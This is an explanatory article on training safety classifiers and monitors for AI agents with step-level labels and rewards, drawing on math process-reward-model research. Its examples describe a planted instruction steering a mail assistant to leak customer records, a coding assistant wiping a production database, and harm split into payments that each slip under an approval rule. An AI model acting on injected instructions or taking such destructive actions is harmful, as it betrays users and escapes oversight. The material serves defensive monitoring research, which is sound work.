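# Training safety classifiers with per-step rewards instead of whole-episode labels

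## What does it mean to train a safety classifier step by step?

A safety classifier is a model that reads what an AI system writes or does and judges whether it is unsafe. Papers also call it a guard, a guardrail, a monitor or an auditor. Early classifiers moderated chat. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, for instance, read a conversation and classify its last message. More recent ones watch agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a shell or a mailbox. With agents, the danger usually lies in an action, and an action that is harmless in one context can do serious damage in another. The classifier therefore reads the user's task, the record of what the agent has done and seen, and usually a description of the available tools. It outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe, and some classifiers add a probability, a risk category or a written explanation.

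Claude Code, a coding agent, now uses one such classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it checks tool calls before they run and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In a company study, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

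Developers train safety classifiers on recorded runs labeled with the correct answers. They can label the whole run or each step separately, and this choice affects what the classifier can learn.

### One run, two kinds of label

An episode is one complete interaction, such as a full response or an agent's whole run. A step is the unit within an episode that the classifier judges, which may be a token, a sentence of reasoning or a tool call. A prefix is everything up to and including the step being judged. For example, suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarize this month's invoices. The assistant makes six tool calls and then returns a good summary.

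| Step | What the assistant does | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the mailbox for invoices | Safe |
| 2 | Opens the first invoice | Safe |
| 3 | Opens the second invoice | Safe |
| 4 | Opens a document containing a planted instruction to send customer records to an outsider | Safe |
| 5 | Looks up the outsider's address | Risk visible |
| 6 | Sends the customer records there | Policy broken |

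The episode label for this run is just "unsafe". *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives the usual rule that a run is unsafe if and only if at least one of its steps is unsafe. The rule covers every step because the last message can look innocent, as the invoice summary does here. But it doesn't cover runs in which every action is permissible and a required one is missing, which are the subject of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026). For example, an agent that grants a contractor temporary access and never revokes it is at fault, even though each recorded action was permissible.

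Step labels need their own rules, and people tend to disagree about step 4, where the assistant loads a document containing hostile text. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as safe because unsafe behavior means acting on a malicious instruction, not just seeing it. There is also a practical reason to label the step safe, since a classifier that judges it before it runs doesn't yet have the document's contents.

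*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed scheme for labeling steps 5 and 6, marking three points in every unsafe run. The signal is the first step at which the risk becomes observable, here step 5. The boundary step is the first step that breaks the safety policy, here step 6. The last preventable step is the latest step at which intervening can still prevent the harm, which in the mail run is also step 6. Looking up an address is information gathering, which the annotation rules don't count as a breach just because something worse follows. Attempting an irreversible act does count, even if the mail server rejects the message. Similarly, *DreamGuard* (2026) labels a step as the first hazard step only if it would cause a concrete hazard, not if it merely looks sensitive or controversial.

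*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scheme that labels each tool call safe, controversial or unsafe, and many datasets use only safe and unsafe. With only two labels, someone has to decide which one applies to step 5.

Per-step rewards provide more information than an episode label, and the difference grows with the length of the run. Earlier agent safety benchmarks averaged between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per run. The benchmark in *AgentDoG2* (2026) averages 49, but an episode label still provides only one bit for the whole run.

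### Three meanings of "per-step"

Papers use "step-level" and "per-step" for three separate things, and a classifier can have any of them without the others.

Step labels, shown in the right-hand column of the table above, apply to the steps of the run being judged. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) attach a safe or unsafe label and a short explanation to each action in their synthetic runs. A developer can use such labels in ordinary supervised training, where the model learns to imitate correct answers without a reward. Labeling each step has a precedent in process reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses that term for models that score each step of a piece of reasoning, and calls models that score the whole response outcome reward models.

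Step rewards score the classifier's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the verdicts and the model shifts toward those that scored well. Suppose the classifier gives six verdicts on the mail run, one per action, and allows every action. A single reward for the whole run would be negative because the records leaked, and it would apply equally to all six verdicts, including the four that correctly allowed steps 1 to 4. Gu and colleagues give this as their reason for scoring each verdict at its own step. Working out which verdicts deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

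Token-level credit applies to the tokens in the classifier's own reasoning. Many classifiers write a paragraph of analysis before they reach the word "safe" or "unsafe", and training adjusts the probability of every token in that paragraph. Feng and colleagues point out that the label concerns one decision but the usual objective averages over tokens, so a response with a long rationale affects the model more than a response with a short one. They give the whole response one score instead of grading tokens individually, and they average the rationale and the verdict separately so that length stops mattering. Gu and colleagues grade each reasoning token. Their training objective is the sum of a decision-level term and a token-level term. The token-level term comes from a teacher, which is a copy of the classifier that can see the annotations.

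The systems differ in their labels, their rewards and how they assign credit to tokens. *AgentDoG* uses episode labels and supervised training, with no rewards. Mou and colleagues used step labels and rewarded each verdict under GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which rewards a sampled answer by how it compares with others in its group), but applied the same credit to every token of the output. StepSafe, the classifier of Gu and colleagues, combines step labels, step rewards and credit that varies by token. An improvement in StepSafe could therefore come from any of the three, and identifying which requires an experiment that removes them one at a time.

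### Judging before the action, auditing after the run

Training a classifier on step labels does not determine when it gives its verdict. An auditor can learn from step labels but still receive only the finished run, outcomes included, so it names the unsafe step after the run has ended. A pre-execution monitor receives the history and one proposed action, and must decide before anyone knows what the action will do. *AgentDoG2* trains different models for the two jobs, while Zheng and colleagues train one model of four billion parameters for both.

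In the mail assistant's case, late detection is of limited use because nobody can unsend customer records. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during a routine migration. The paper compares two hypothetical detectors with the same 90% accuracy, one that raises its alarm at step 4 of 20 and another that does so at step 20. Ordinary scores don't distinguish them, although only the first leaves time to intervene.

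A monitor can also interrupt too early. If it halts the mail assistant at step 1, it prevents the leak but also the summary, and it has no evidence to justify stopping. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures this timing in 1,139 runs, each marked with a window from the first visible sign of risk until just before the action that makes harm irreversible. Sixteen general-purpose models decided, turn by turn, whether to interrupt. The best, GPT-4o, interrupted inside the window and identified the correct type of risk in 40.74% of runs. Late interruptions averaged under 1%, while premature ones averaged 46.61%. This suggests that premature interruptions deserve as much attention as late ones, though the models were older and had no special training for the task. Every run in the benchmark was heading for a hazard, so the figures do not show how often the same models would interrupt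 harmless work.

### Counting catches and false alarms

The standard measures all come from one table of counts. The numbers here are invented for a classifier that monitors 100 unsafe and 100 safe runs.

| Outcome | Unsafe runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in time to prevent the harm | 70 | – |
| Flagged only after the harm | 10 | – |
| Flagged at any point | 80 | 15 |
| Never flagged | 20 | 85 |
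| Total | 100 | 100 |

Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the classifier flags at any point, here 80%. Anthropic's 89% is also a recall, but it was measured on single commands, all of them dangerous, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs flagged at any point, 15%, and the pass rate is the share never flagged, 85%. The miss rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the classifier fails to intervene in time. It is 30% here because the ten late alarms count as misses. Gu and colleagues report the miss rate as ASR and the pass rate as utility.

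A large share of a classifier's alarms can come too late. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time.

Youden's J puts catches and false alarms into one number:

J = recall + pass rate − 1

For the invented classifier, J = 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65. Papers often multiply J by 100. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but a pass rate of zero, so its J is zero. A classifier that flags nothing also has a J of zero. J is therefore a useful check on low miss rates. ShieldAgent, a classifier that Gu and colleagues used for comparison, missed 4.7% of unsafe runs but passed only 34.7% of safe ones, for a J of 30.8. The smaller version of StepSafe missed 27.6% of unsafe runs and passed 80.0% of safe ones, for a J of 53.0.

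Accuracy hides a classifier's failure to catch unsafe steps when most steps are safe. On one 1,220-step benchmark in *AgentDoG2*, Qwen3Guard scored 71.2% accuracy without catching a single unsafe step, because about 71% of the steps are safe. *AgentDoG2* therefore also reports worst-class recall, the lower of recall on safe steps and recall on unsafe steps, and Qwen3Guard's score on that measure is zero.

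The rarity of unsafe runs and the length of each run both affect how to read these figures. Felicia and colleagues built their large test set so that 8.1% of runs are unsafe. Among 1,000 such runs, the invented classifier would flag about 65 of the 81 unsafe ones and about 138 of the 919 safe ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. In longer runs, false alarms are more likely, and one is enough to flag a safe run. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, a run of n safe steps passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 94% for six steps and 61% for 49. Real errors probably cluster in particular runs, which would reduce the effect, but a false-alarm rate that looks negligible per step can still stop a lot of legitimate work.

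Researchers also disagree about how to score a premature alarm in an unsafe run. If the classifier halts the mail assistant at step 2, Gu and colleagues count the harm as prevented when they compute the miss rate. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for stopping early, because they consider the alarm false if the assistant has not yet done anything wrong.

### Two claims for step supervision

The case for step labels and step rewards rests on two claims. The first is that they improve localization, which means identifying the step at which an episode becomes unsafe. In the mail run, a step label marks step 6. An episode label doesn't show whether the problem was the planted document, the address lookup or the final message, so a classifier trained on episode labels has to learn the difference by comparing many runs.

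The other claim concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier assigns a 30% chance of being unsafe to each of a thousand actions, about 300 of them should be unsafe. An operator who wants to block actions above some level of risk, and send doubtful ones to a person, needs calibrated probabilities. Step labels let the operator check them action by action. They also make clear that each probability refers to a single action rather than the whole run. At step 2 of the mail run, the chance that the run will end badly may be appreciable if attackers target the mailbox, while the chance that opening this invoice breaks the policy is close to zero.

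## What did checking mathematical reasoning step by step teach about training detectors?

Step supervision began with school mathematics. A language model that solves a word problem writes out its reasoning line by line, and a line can be wrong even when the final answer is right. Researchers wanted to train a second model, called a verifier or reward model, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They could train it on whether the final answer was right, which a program can check easily, or on a label for each line, which people had to provide at first.

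The verifier is a classifier that reads the solution so far and outputs a probability that it is correct, much as a safety classifier judges an agent's next action. It is easy to overlook that the verifier is a classifier because the early studies mostly tested verifiers on picking the best of many solutions written by a separate model, the generator.

### Final answers against step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of these two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators compared each model-written solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The outcome-trained verifier learned from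 many more solutions, 96 sampled per problem, and its label at every step was whether the final answer was right.

Each verifier then helped choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome-trained verifier and 14.1% with the step-trained one. Among chosen solutions with the right answer, 4.4% and 3.5%, respectively, contained a faulty step. A plain majority vote did much worse, with 22.3% wrong answers and faulty steps in 11.4% of the solutions with right answers. The gap between the verifiers is too small to mean much. The 4.4% could be as low as 0.6% if both raters had to see an error, or as high as 8.3% if one was enough. The step-trained verifier also started from the outcome-trained one's weights, so it had already learned from final answers.

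More surprisingly, the outcome-trained verifier agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than computing the final answer internally. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, because in mathematics a faulty step rarely leads to the right answer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, harder problems from the MATH dataset and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked steps positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative one. The team mainly showed them solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier,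 since the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation, this selection made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

The step-trained verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. On recent science and mathematics exams that the base model could not have seen, its accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained verifier and 61.3% for majority voting. But the two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

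A smaller experiment used the large step-trained verifier in place of human labelers to train small verifiers on identical sets of solutions. One group learned from step labels up to the first error. Another got one label per solution, "correct" only if the large verifier accepted every step, and a third learned from the final answer alone. The verifiers trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large verifier's whole-solution labels still clearly outperformed those trained on final-answer checks, which approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

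Part of the advantage of step labels over final-answer labels comes from accuracy, and a developer can get that part with one careful label per solution. The rest comes from showing where the error is. Lightman and colleagues explain this as credit assignment, because most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, and marking another one wrong adds little information. A safety classifier's episode label is closer to the careful whole-solution label than to the final-answer label, because it also depends on every step.

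The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The data of Lightman and colleagues suggest that a few step labels and many outcome labels produce similar verifiers, and this is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. On the easiest problems, the outcome-trained verifier got slightly worse as the pool of candidate solutions grew, because a bigger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it mistook for a correct one. The step-trained verifier's performance held steady. This difference matters for a detector when an attacker can try many variations.

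### From step labels to a loss and a score

A process reward model learns by ordinary classification. Let yₜ be 1 if the label says that the solution is correct up to step t, and 0 otherwise. Let qₜ be the model's probability of "correct" at that point. The loss over M labeled steps, as set out by Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, is

L = −(1/M) Σ [yₜ log qₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − qₜ)]

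Suppose a solution has three steps, the third is wrong, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. The steps' losses are −log 0.9 = 0.11, −log 0.8 = 0.22 and −log 0.7 = 0.36, which average 0.23. Outcome training can use the same formula with the final result as the label for every step. If the answer is wrong, all three labels become 0, the average loss rises to 1.42, and training lowers the scores of the two correct steps.

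An outcome-trained verifier's score at an early step therefore predicts whether the solution will reach a correct answer, not whether that step is correct. In the mail run, this was the difference between the risk that the whole run goes wrong and the risk of opening one invoice.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues write the objective in terms of where the first error occurs. The probability that the first error is at step j is the product of the q values for all earlier steps, multiplied by 1 − qⱼ. In the example, that gives 0.10 for step 1, 0.18 for step 2, 0.504 for step 3 and 0.216 for no error at all. When labels stop at the first error, making the true position more probable is the same as reducing the loss above, apart from how solutions of different lengths are weighted.

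To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. The usual choices are the product, the minimum and the score of the last step. They can disagree, as with these invented solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for each of ten steps | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.98, 0.65, 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

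The product treats the scores as the chance that each successive step is correct, and it penalizes length, so solution A ranks below B even though B contains a doubtful step. The last-step score also ranks B higher, because it leaves out the doubtful step in the middle. The last-step score works better if the model was trained on labels that stay low after an error, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues.

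When picking answers, it barely matters how the step scores are combined into one score. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% accuracy with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and Gadetsky and colleagues found the last step's score marginally better than the product. The choice matters more for a safety monitor. With a product, small doubts about each step add up over a long harmless run until the run looks unsafe. The minimum depends only on the worst step, which fits the rule that one unsafe step makes a run unsafe.

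### Scoring the detection itself

Picking good answers is a weak test of a detector because a verifier passes whenever it scores a correct solution above the wrong ones, even if it can't locate any errors.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a classifier can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. The benchmark does not score steps after the first error because their correctness is debatable, since a calculation can be valid algebra and still start from a wrong value.

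Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors in ProcessBench, with reference solutions to help them. The team dropped any solution on which no three out of five annotators agreed. This removed about 30% of solutions, so ProcessBench scores leave out the most disputed cases. The final answer is an unreliable label for whether the steps are correct. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, but 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

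ProcessBench reports what it calls F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty solutions) × (accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two)

A detector gets credit on a faulty solution only if it identifies the exact step containing the error. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a general mathematics model prompted to act as a judge. On Omni-MATH, it passed 96.3% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 19.0% of the faulty ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, is 2 × 19.0 × 96.3 / 115.3 = 31.7, whereas a plain average would give a respectable-looking 57.7. A classifier that never reports an error scores zero. This F1 shouldn't be compared with the usual F1, which combines precision and recall.

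Testing whether a classifier finds the first error doesn't show which kinds of error it misses. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, giving 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Its nine categories include redundant steps, circular logic, contradictions between steps, missing conditions and false statements made with great confidence. One category contains only correct alternative solutions, to test whether the classifier accepts them.

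People scored 83.8 overall, and the best model at publication scored 68.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialized process reward model, did much better on confident falsehoods (78.6) than on redundancy (50.4). Because GPT-4o edited the errors in, a good score may partly reflect skill at spotting its edits.

### Detection with and without human step labels

Newer systems differ in what the classifier learns from. Gadetsky and colleagues use no labels. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains its classifier on step labels generated automatically by checking how often continuations of a partial solution reach the right answer. Gan and colleagues combine human step labels with final answers. Zhang and colleagues let the classifier read the rest of the solution before judging a step.

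| Classifier | Learned from | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only baseline of Gan and colleagues | Final answers | 37.6 |
| Supervised baseline of Xiong and colleagues | Automatic step labels | 39.7 |
| Unsupervised model of Gadetsky and colleagues | No labels | 48.4 |
| Step-only baseline of Gan and colleagues | Human step labels | 56.6 |
| StepWiser | Automatic step labels, with reinforcement learning | 61.9 |
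| Reasoning state propagation | Human step labels and final answers | 65.8 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | Analyses by a stronger model, then hard cases from PRM800K | 75.8 |

The studies use different base models, so comparisons within a single study are safest. The most informative comes from Gan and colleagues, whose outcome-only baseline was better than their step-only baseline at picking answers (73.9% against 69.1%) but far worse at finding the first error (37.6 against 56.6). Anyone who measured only answer picking would have chosen the worse detector.

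Their own method, reasoning state propagation, gives each step two probabilities. The break probability is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid until then, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If the reasoning is valid with probability 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.1, the probability that the reasoning is valid after that step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Only the last state gets a label, which comes from the final answer, and the training signal reaches earlier steps through this chain of updates. When the team stopped the signal from flowing back, F1 fell from 65.8 to 61.8.

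The method scored 56.2 with final answers alone, close to the 58.3 it scored with step labels alone. Much of the outcome-only baseline's weakness may therefore come from copying one label onto every step. The full method scored below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had many more step labels and reached 70.5.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a classifier to locate errors in reasoning without telling it any answers. They insert a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step and measure how probable a language model finds each mark. The model scores several solutions together, with earlier ones serving as examples for later ones, and reinforcement learning trains the classifier to choose the error positions that score highest. The classifier scored about 11 points higher on average than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The team had to correct the joint score because it could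 rise sharply when every solution received the same label, regardless of where the errors were. Their classifier picked answers about as well as one trained on human labels in the same setup, but they concede that it may be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors.

Human labels seem to help most on unfamiliar, harder problems. Zhang and colleagues report scores for two seven-billion-parameter classifiers built on Qwen2.5-Math, one trained on automatic labels and the other on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset. On GSM8K, the classifier trained on automatic labels scored 70.8 and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the harder Omni-MATH, they scored 21.0 and 44.3 respectively. Their training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

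StepWiser shows that the training method can matter as much as the source of the labels. The StepWiser model writes an analysis of a step before giving a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the automatic label. A classifier trained on the same labels with ordinary supervision scored 39.7, compared with 61.9 for StepWiser. With a slightly different labeling rule, replacing supervised training with reinforcement learning raised F1 from 35.7 to 47.9, and having the model also write out its reasoning raised it to 60.5. Another team's judge, trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, scored 43.9. Xiong and colleagues take this as strong evidence for step labels, but that judge's training also differed in other ways.

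The judge was normally trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. When the share of correct steps rose to 56.5%, F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because the judge drifted toward calling everything correct. In agent runs, safe steps usually outnumber unsafe ones by much more than that, so a safety classifier trained on unbalanced data could drift toward calling everything safe.

Classifiers also judge a step more accurately when they can see the steps that follow. When Zhang and colleagues gave their classifier the later steps, the share of cases in which it flagged the wrong step fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. A step that seems strange at first often makes sense once the solution comes back to it. An auditor could use this later context, but a pre-execution monitor has to judge each step before the later ones exist.

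Every classifier in the table scores below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that Zhang and colleagues list at 87.9 with prompting alone. Training on step labels makes a given model a better detector, but a more capable model may do better without specialized training.

### What may not carry over to safety

Some evidence suggests that step-by-step checking transfers beyond mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' larger model found the earliest error in 54.0% of agent runs without being adapted to agents. However, those errors were task failures, and safety violations are harder to define.

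A proof step is right or wrong by shared rules, and the problem statement usually contains everything needed to check it. But whether an action is unsafe depends on permission and context. Sending customer records to an outsider breaks the policy in the mail run, but the same tool call would be fine if the user had asked the assistant to send them to the company's auditor. The record of the run may not show who authorized what. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action isn't clear-cut, so developers of process reward models for agents have to estimate it from outcomes. It also points to recent work that trains step verifiers with formal verification tools. Using such tools for safety would require writing the permissions in a form that a program can check.

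Outcomes are also a worse guide to safety than to mathematics. A faulty step in a calculation tends to make the answer wrong, which is probably why outcome-trained verifiers learned to check steps at all. But the mail assistant leaks the records and still returns a good summary. Uesato and colleagues expected this problem in other fields, where bad behavior can improve the measured result, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding only outcome verdicts can strengthen step checking, but its argument depends on the validity of the steps determining the outcome. That condition holds when an episode's label is based on the safety of every step, but not when it is based on task success or on whether anyone noticed harm.

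A mathematical solution can recover completely from an arithmetic slip, but an agent can't always undo a mistake. It can revoke access it granted wrongly, but it can't unsend an email, so a later good step shouldn't always restore a run to "safe".

Finally, harm can build up from steps that each look fine. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent pays any supplier more than $10,000 in a day, and the agent makes four payments of $3,000 to the same one. A classifier trained to judge actions one at a time could score all four as safe, and neither the minimum nor the product of those scores would reveal the problem. The labels of Uesato and colleagues suggest a solution, because they mark whether everything up to a given point is acceptable. By that standard, the fourth payment is the boundary step, and the classifier needs to take the first three into account to recognize it.

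## Where do step labels come from, and what do they cost?

Someone has to read the first three $3,000 payments and know the approval rule to label the fourth unsafe. Recorded agent runs rarely come with step labels, because most public benchmarks give each run a single label. Developers get step labels by paying people, asking a language model, generating runs around a planned unsafe step, or looking at what happens after each step. These methods differ in price and in what an "unsafe" label on a step means.

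### People mark the step

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* that finding the risky step in a long run is labor-intensive and requires expertise. Human step labels are therefore more common in test sets, which are small, than in training sets.

For *OS-Sentinel*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test set by hand for agents that operate mobile phones. They collected human-written instructions likely to lead to trouble and let agents carry them out in an Android emulator. Annotators then cleaned up the recordings and marked the first unsafe step in each of 102 unsafe runs. The set also has 102 safe runs, 51 of which are unsafe runs with the violation corrected. A detector that reacts to the subject matter instead of the violation will raise false alarms on these corrected runs.

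People can also correct step labels that a model proposes. For *DreamGuard*, GPT-5.1 proposed the first hazard step in each unsafe run. Two annotators independently reviewed the proposal against the record and the consequences of each action, and the team settled their disagreements. Runs whose records didn't support a reliable answer kept their episode labels but were excluded from the timing measures. The model's proposal saves the annotators some searching, but it may also bias both toward the same wrong step.

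The team used this procedure only for test sets. It trained its classifier on SafetyDrift, a benchmark that already had step labels, and stretched each label further by deriving a second target from it. If the first hazard is at step h, the prefix ending at an earlier step t gets a risk target of

exp(−(h − t − 1) / 1.5)

for the three steps before the hazard, and zero before that. In the mail run the hazard is step 6, so the target is 1 at step 5, 0.51 at step 4, 0.26 at step 3 and zero at steps 1 and 2. The 0.26 at step 3, where the assistant opens an ordinary invoice, reflects only how near the trouble is. The curve is an assumption about how risk builds up, and it has the same shape for every run whatever the agent was doing.

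### A language model reads the finished run

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labeled the three landmarks in StepSafe (the first visible signal, the boundary step and the last preventable step). Gu and colleagues gave it the complete run with its episode label and told it to audit every agent action in order. User messages and tool outputs count only as context, so a malicious request isn't a violation if the agent refuses it. For an unsafe run, the model returns the step number of each landmark. If no earlier action showed signs of the violation, the signal and the boundary are the same step.

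A fixed rule turns the three landmarks into step targets. The target is "continue" before the signal, "ask" (for clarification) from the signal until the step before the boundary, and "stop" from the boundary through the last preventable step. Later steps get no target, because stopping no longer prevents anything. In the mail run the landmarks are 5, 6 and 6, which gives four steps of "continue", one "ask" and one "stop". A safe run needs no landmarks, because the target is "continue" at every step.

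The labeling model is shown how the run ends, while the classifier judging step 5 is not. An address lookup seems much more suspicious to a reader who has already seen the customer records go out. Gu and colleagues try to limit this hindsight with a second model, the verifier, which sees only the prefix and the proposed label and can accept, revise or reject the label. Its instructions list common labeling mistakes, such as treating a proposed action as already done, or assuming that the agent has permission to use a tool because the tool is available. A program then checks that every quotation matches the record and that no label refers to later events.

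The reinforcement-learning stage used 22,000 steps labeled this way, from 3,184 runs, or about seven steps per run. About 85% of those labels are "continue". A classifier trained on all of them with ordinary supervised training, one step at a time, missed 67.1% of unsafe runs and reached a J of only 24.5. A similar classifier trained on 2,402 selected steps reached 46.2. Class balance explains part of the difference, because keeping every "ask" and "stop" step and thinning out the "continue" steps raised J to 40.1. For supervised training at least, which steps are labeled seems to matter more than how many.

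### Building runs around a known unsafe step

A developer who inserts a violation into a run already knows where it is. Huang and colleagues did an early version of this with agents' plans, which list the intended actions before any of them runs. One model writes a harmless plan, and a second inserts a risk by changing one action, replacing several consecutive actions, abandoning the task for a harmful ending, or adding a harmful detour that returns to the original last action so that the plan seems to finish properly.

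The actions the program changed are known, but the classifier is trained to judge the whole plan, labeling it harmless or risky, naming the type of risk and giving an explanation. Editing the middle of a plan may also leave later actions that no longer make sense, and a classifier could then learn to spot clumsy edits. To make this less likely, Huang and colleagues filter the edited plans with a model that rates each one on five qualities, including causal consistency.

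StepGen, the data generator that Zheng and colleagues built for StepGuard, keeps the location of the unsafe step and regenerates everything after it. It starts with a sampled risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model drafts a plausible task and turns it into a structured plan, which must contain exactly one unsafe action. If it doesn't, the program has the model write another. The model then follows the plan step by step, writing the agent's actions and most of the tools' replies. For a planted instruction, the hostile text is in the agent's context when it chooses the unsafe action, so that this action is the first unsafe decision.

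Next the program cuts the run just before the unsafe action and writes two safe endings to the same beginning. It also writes a separate, harmless run with the same set of tools. Applied to the mail assistant, one group might look like this:

| Run | Beginning | What the agent then does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Steps 1 to 5 of the mail run | Sends the records to the outsider | Unsafe |
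| Refusal | The same | Declines to send them and stops | Safe |
| Safe alternative | The same | Points out the planted instruction and writes the summary | Safe |
| Harmless reuse | A different task | Sends records to the company's auditor, as the user asked | Safe |

In the first three runs, the classifier can't use the beginning to tell safe from unsafe, so it has to judge the action. The fourth run keeps it from learning to treat sending email as a danger sign in itself. For 15 especially sensitive tools, including payment services and the command line, StepGen also pairs each unsafe use with an authorized use of the same tool.

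Many of the generated groups are unusable. In one batch of 5,250, only 1,630 (31%) passed both rounds of filtering. The first round, mostly mechanical checks of format and tool calls, removed about 4%. In the second, a language model scored each remaining group from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including whether the planned unsafe step was actually the unsafe one. A group needed at least 14 of the 18 points and no zeros to pass. GLM-5.1 wrote the plans, played the agent, labeled the steps and scored the results, so an error about what counts as unsafe could go undetected at every stage.

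Zheng and colleagues tested two parts of this design with supervised training alone, starting from the same model and using the same number of examples each time:

| Change to the training data | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on intermediate prefixes | Average accuracy on three sets of whole runs | 80.4 | 83.8 |
| Labels on intermediate prefixes | Average F1 on the same sets | 82.0 | 83.4 |
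| Harmless reuse of tools | F1 on TS-Bench-Harm, which tests single steps | 69.2 | 75.2 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the unsafe class. Because the training sets were the same size, the gain can't come from extra data, which makes this better evidence for step labels than most comparisons. Labels on prefixes improved verdicts even on whole runs, where an episode label would seem to be enough.

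The gains are modest, though, and another experiment in the same paper suggests how noisy the scores are. When the team removed 186 of the 3,000 supervised examples to rule out overlap with the test tools, F1 on TS-Bench-Harm fell from 78.2 to 74.6, while F1 on R-Judge, a set of whole runs, rose from 88.5 to 90.6. Since that change moved scores by two to four points, the six-point gain from harmless tool use looks fairly solid, but the 1.4-point gain in F1 from prefix labels could be noise. The 3.4-point gain in accuracy is somewhere in between. The harmless examples were meant to prevent false alarms on harmless uses of sensitive tools, but such uses still caused 134 of the finished StepGuard's 307 false alarms in the static tests.

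A classifier trained on constructed data may learn only the risks that someone thought to construct. Zheng and colleagues also tried training on only two of their eight sources of risk, malicious requests and planted instructions, without increasing the number of examples. Accuracy on the other six sources was 74.9%, compared with 76.8% when training covered all eight and 49.6% for the untrained model. So a developer may not need to construct examples of every kind of risk. But all eight sources come from one list of risks, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on a risk outside that list.

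Gu and colleagues also constructed 512 unsafe runs, each paired with a harmless version that is identical up to the boundary and then differs in one respect, such as a permission, a recipient or the agent's action. They aimed 328 of the pairs at mistakes their own classifier was making and the other 184 at types of violation that were rare in recorded runs. Constructing runs lets researchers include unusual violations that they might hardly ever find by labeling existing runs.

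### Judging a prefix by where it leads

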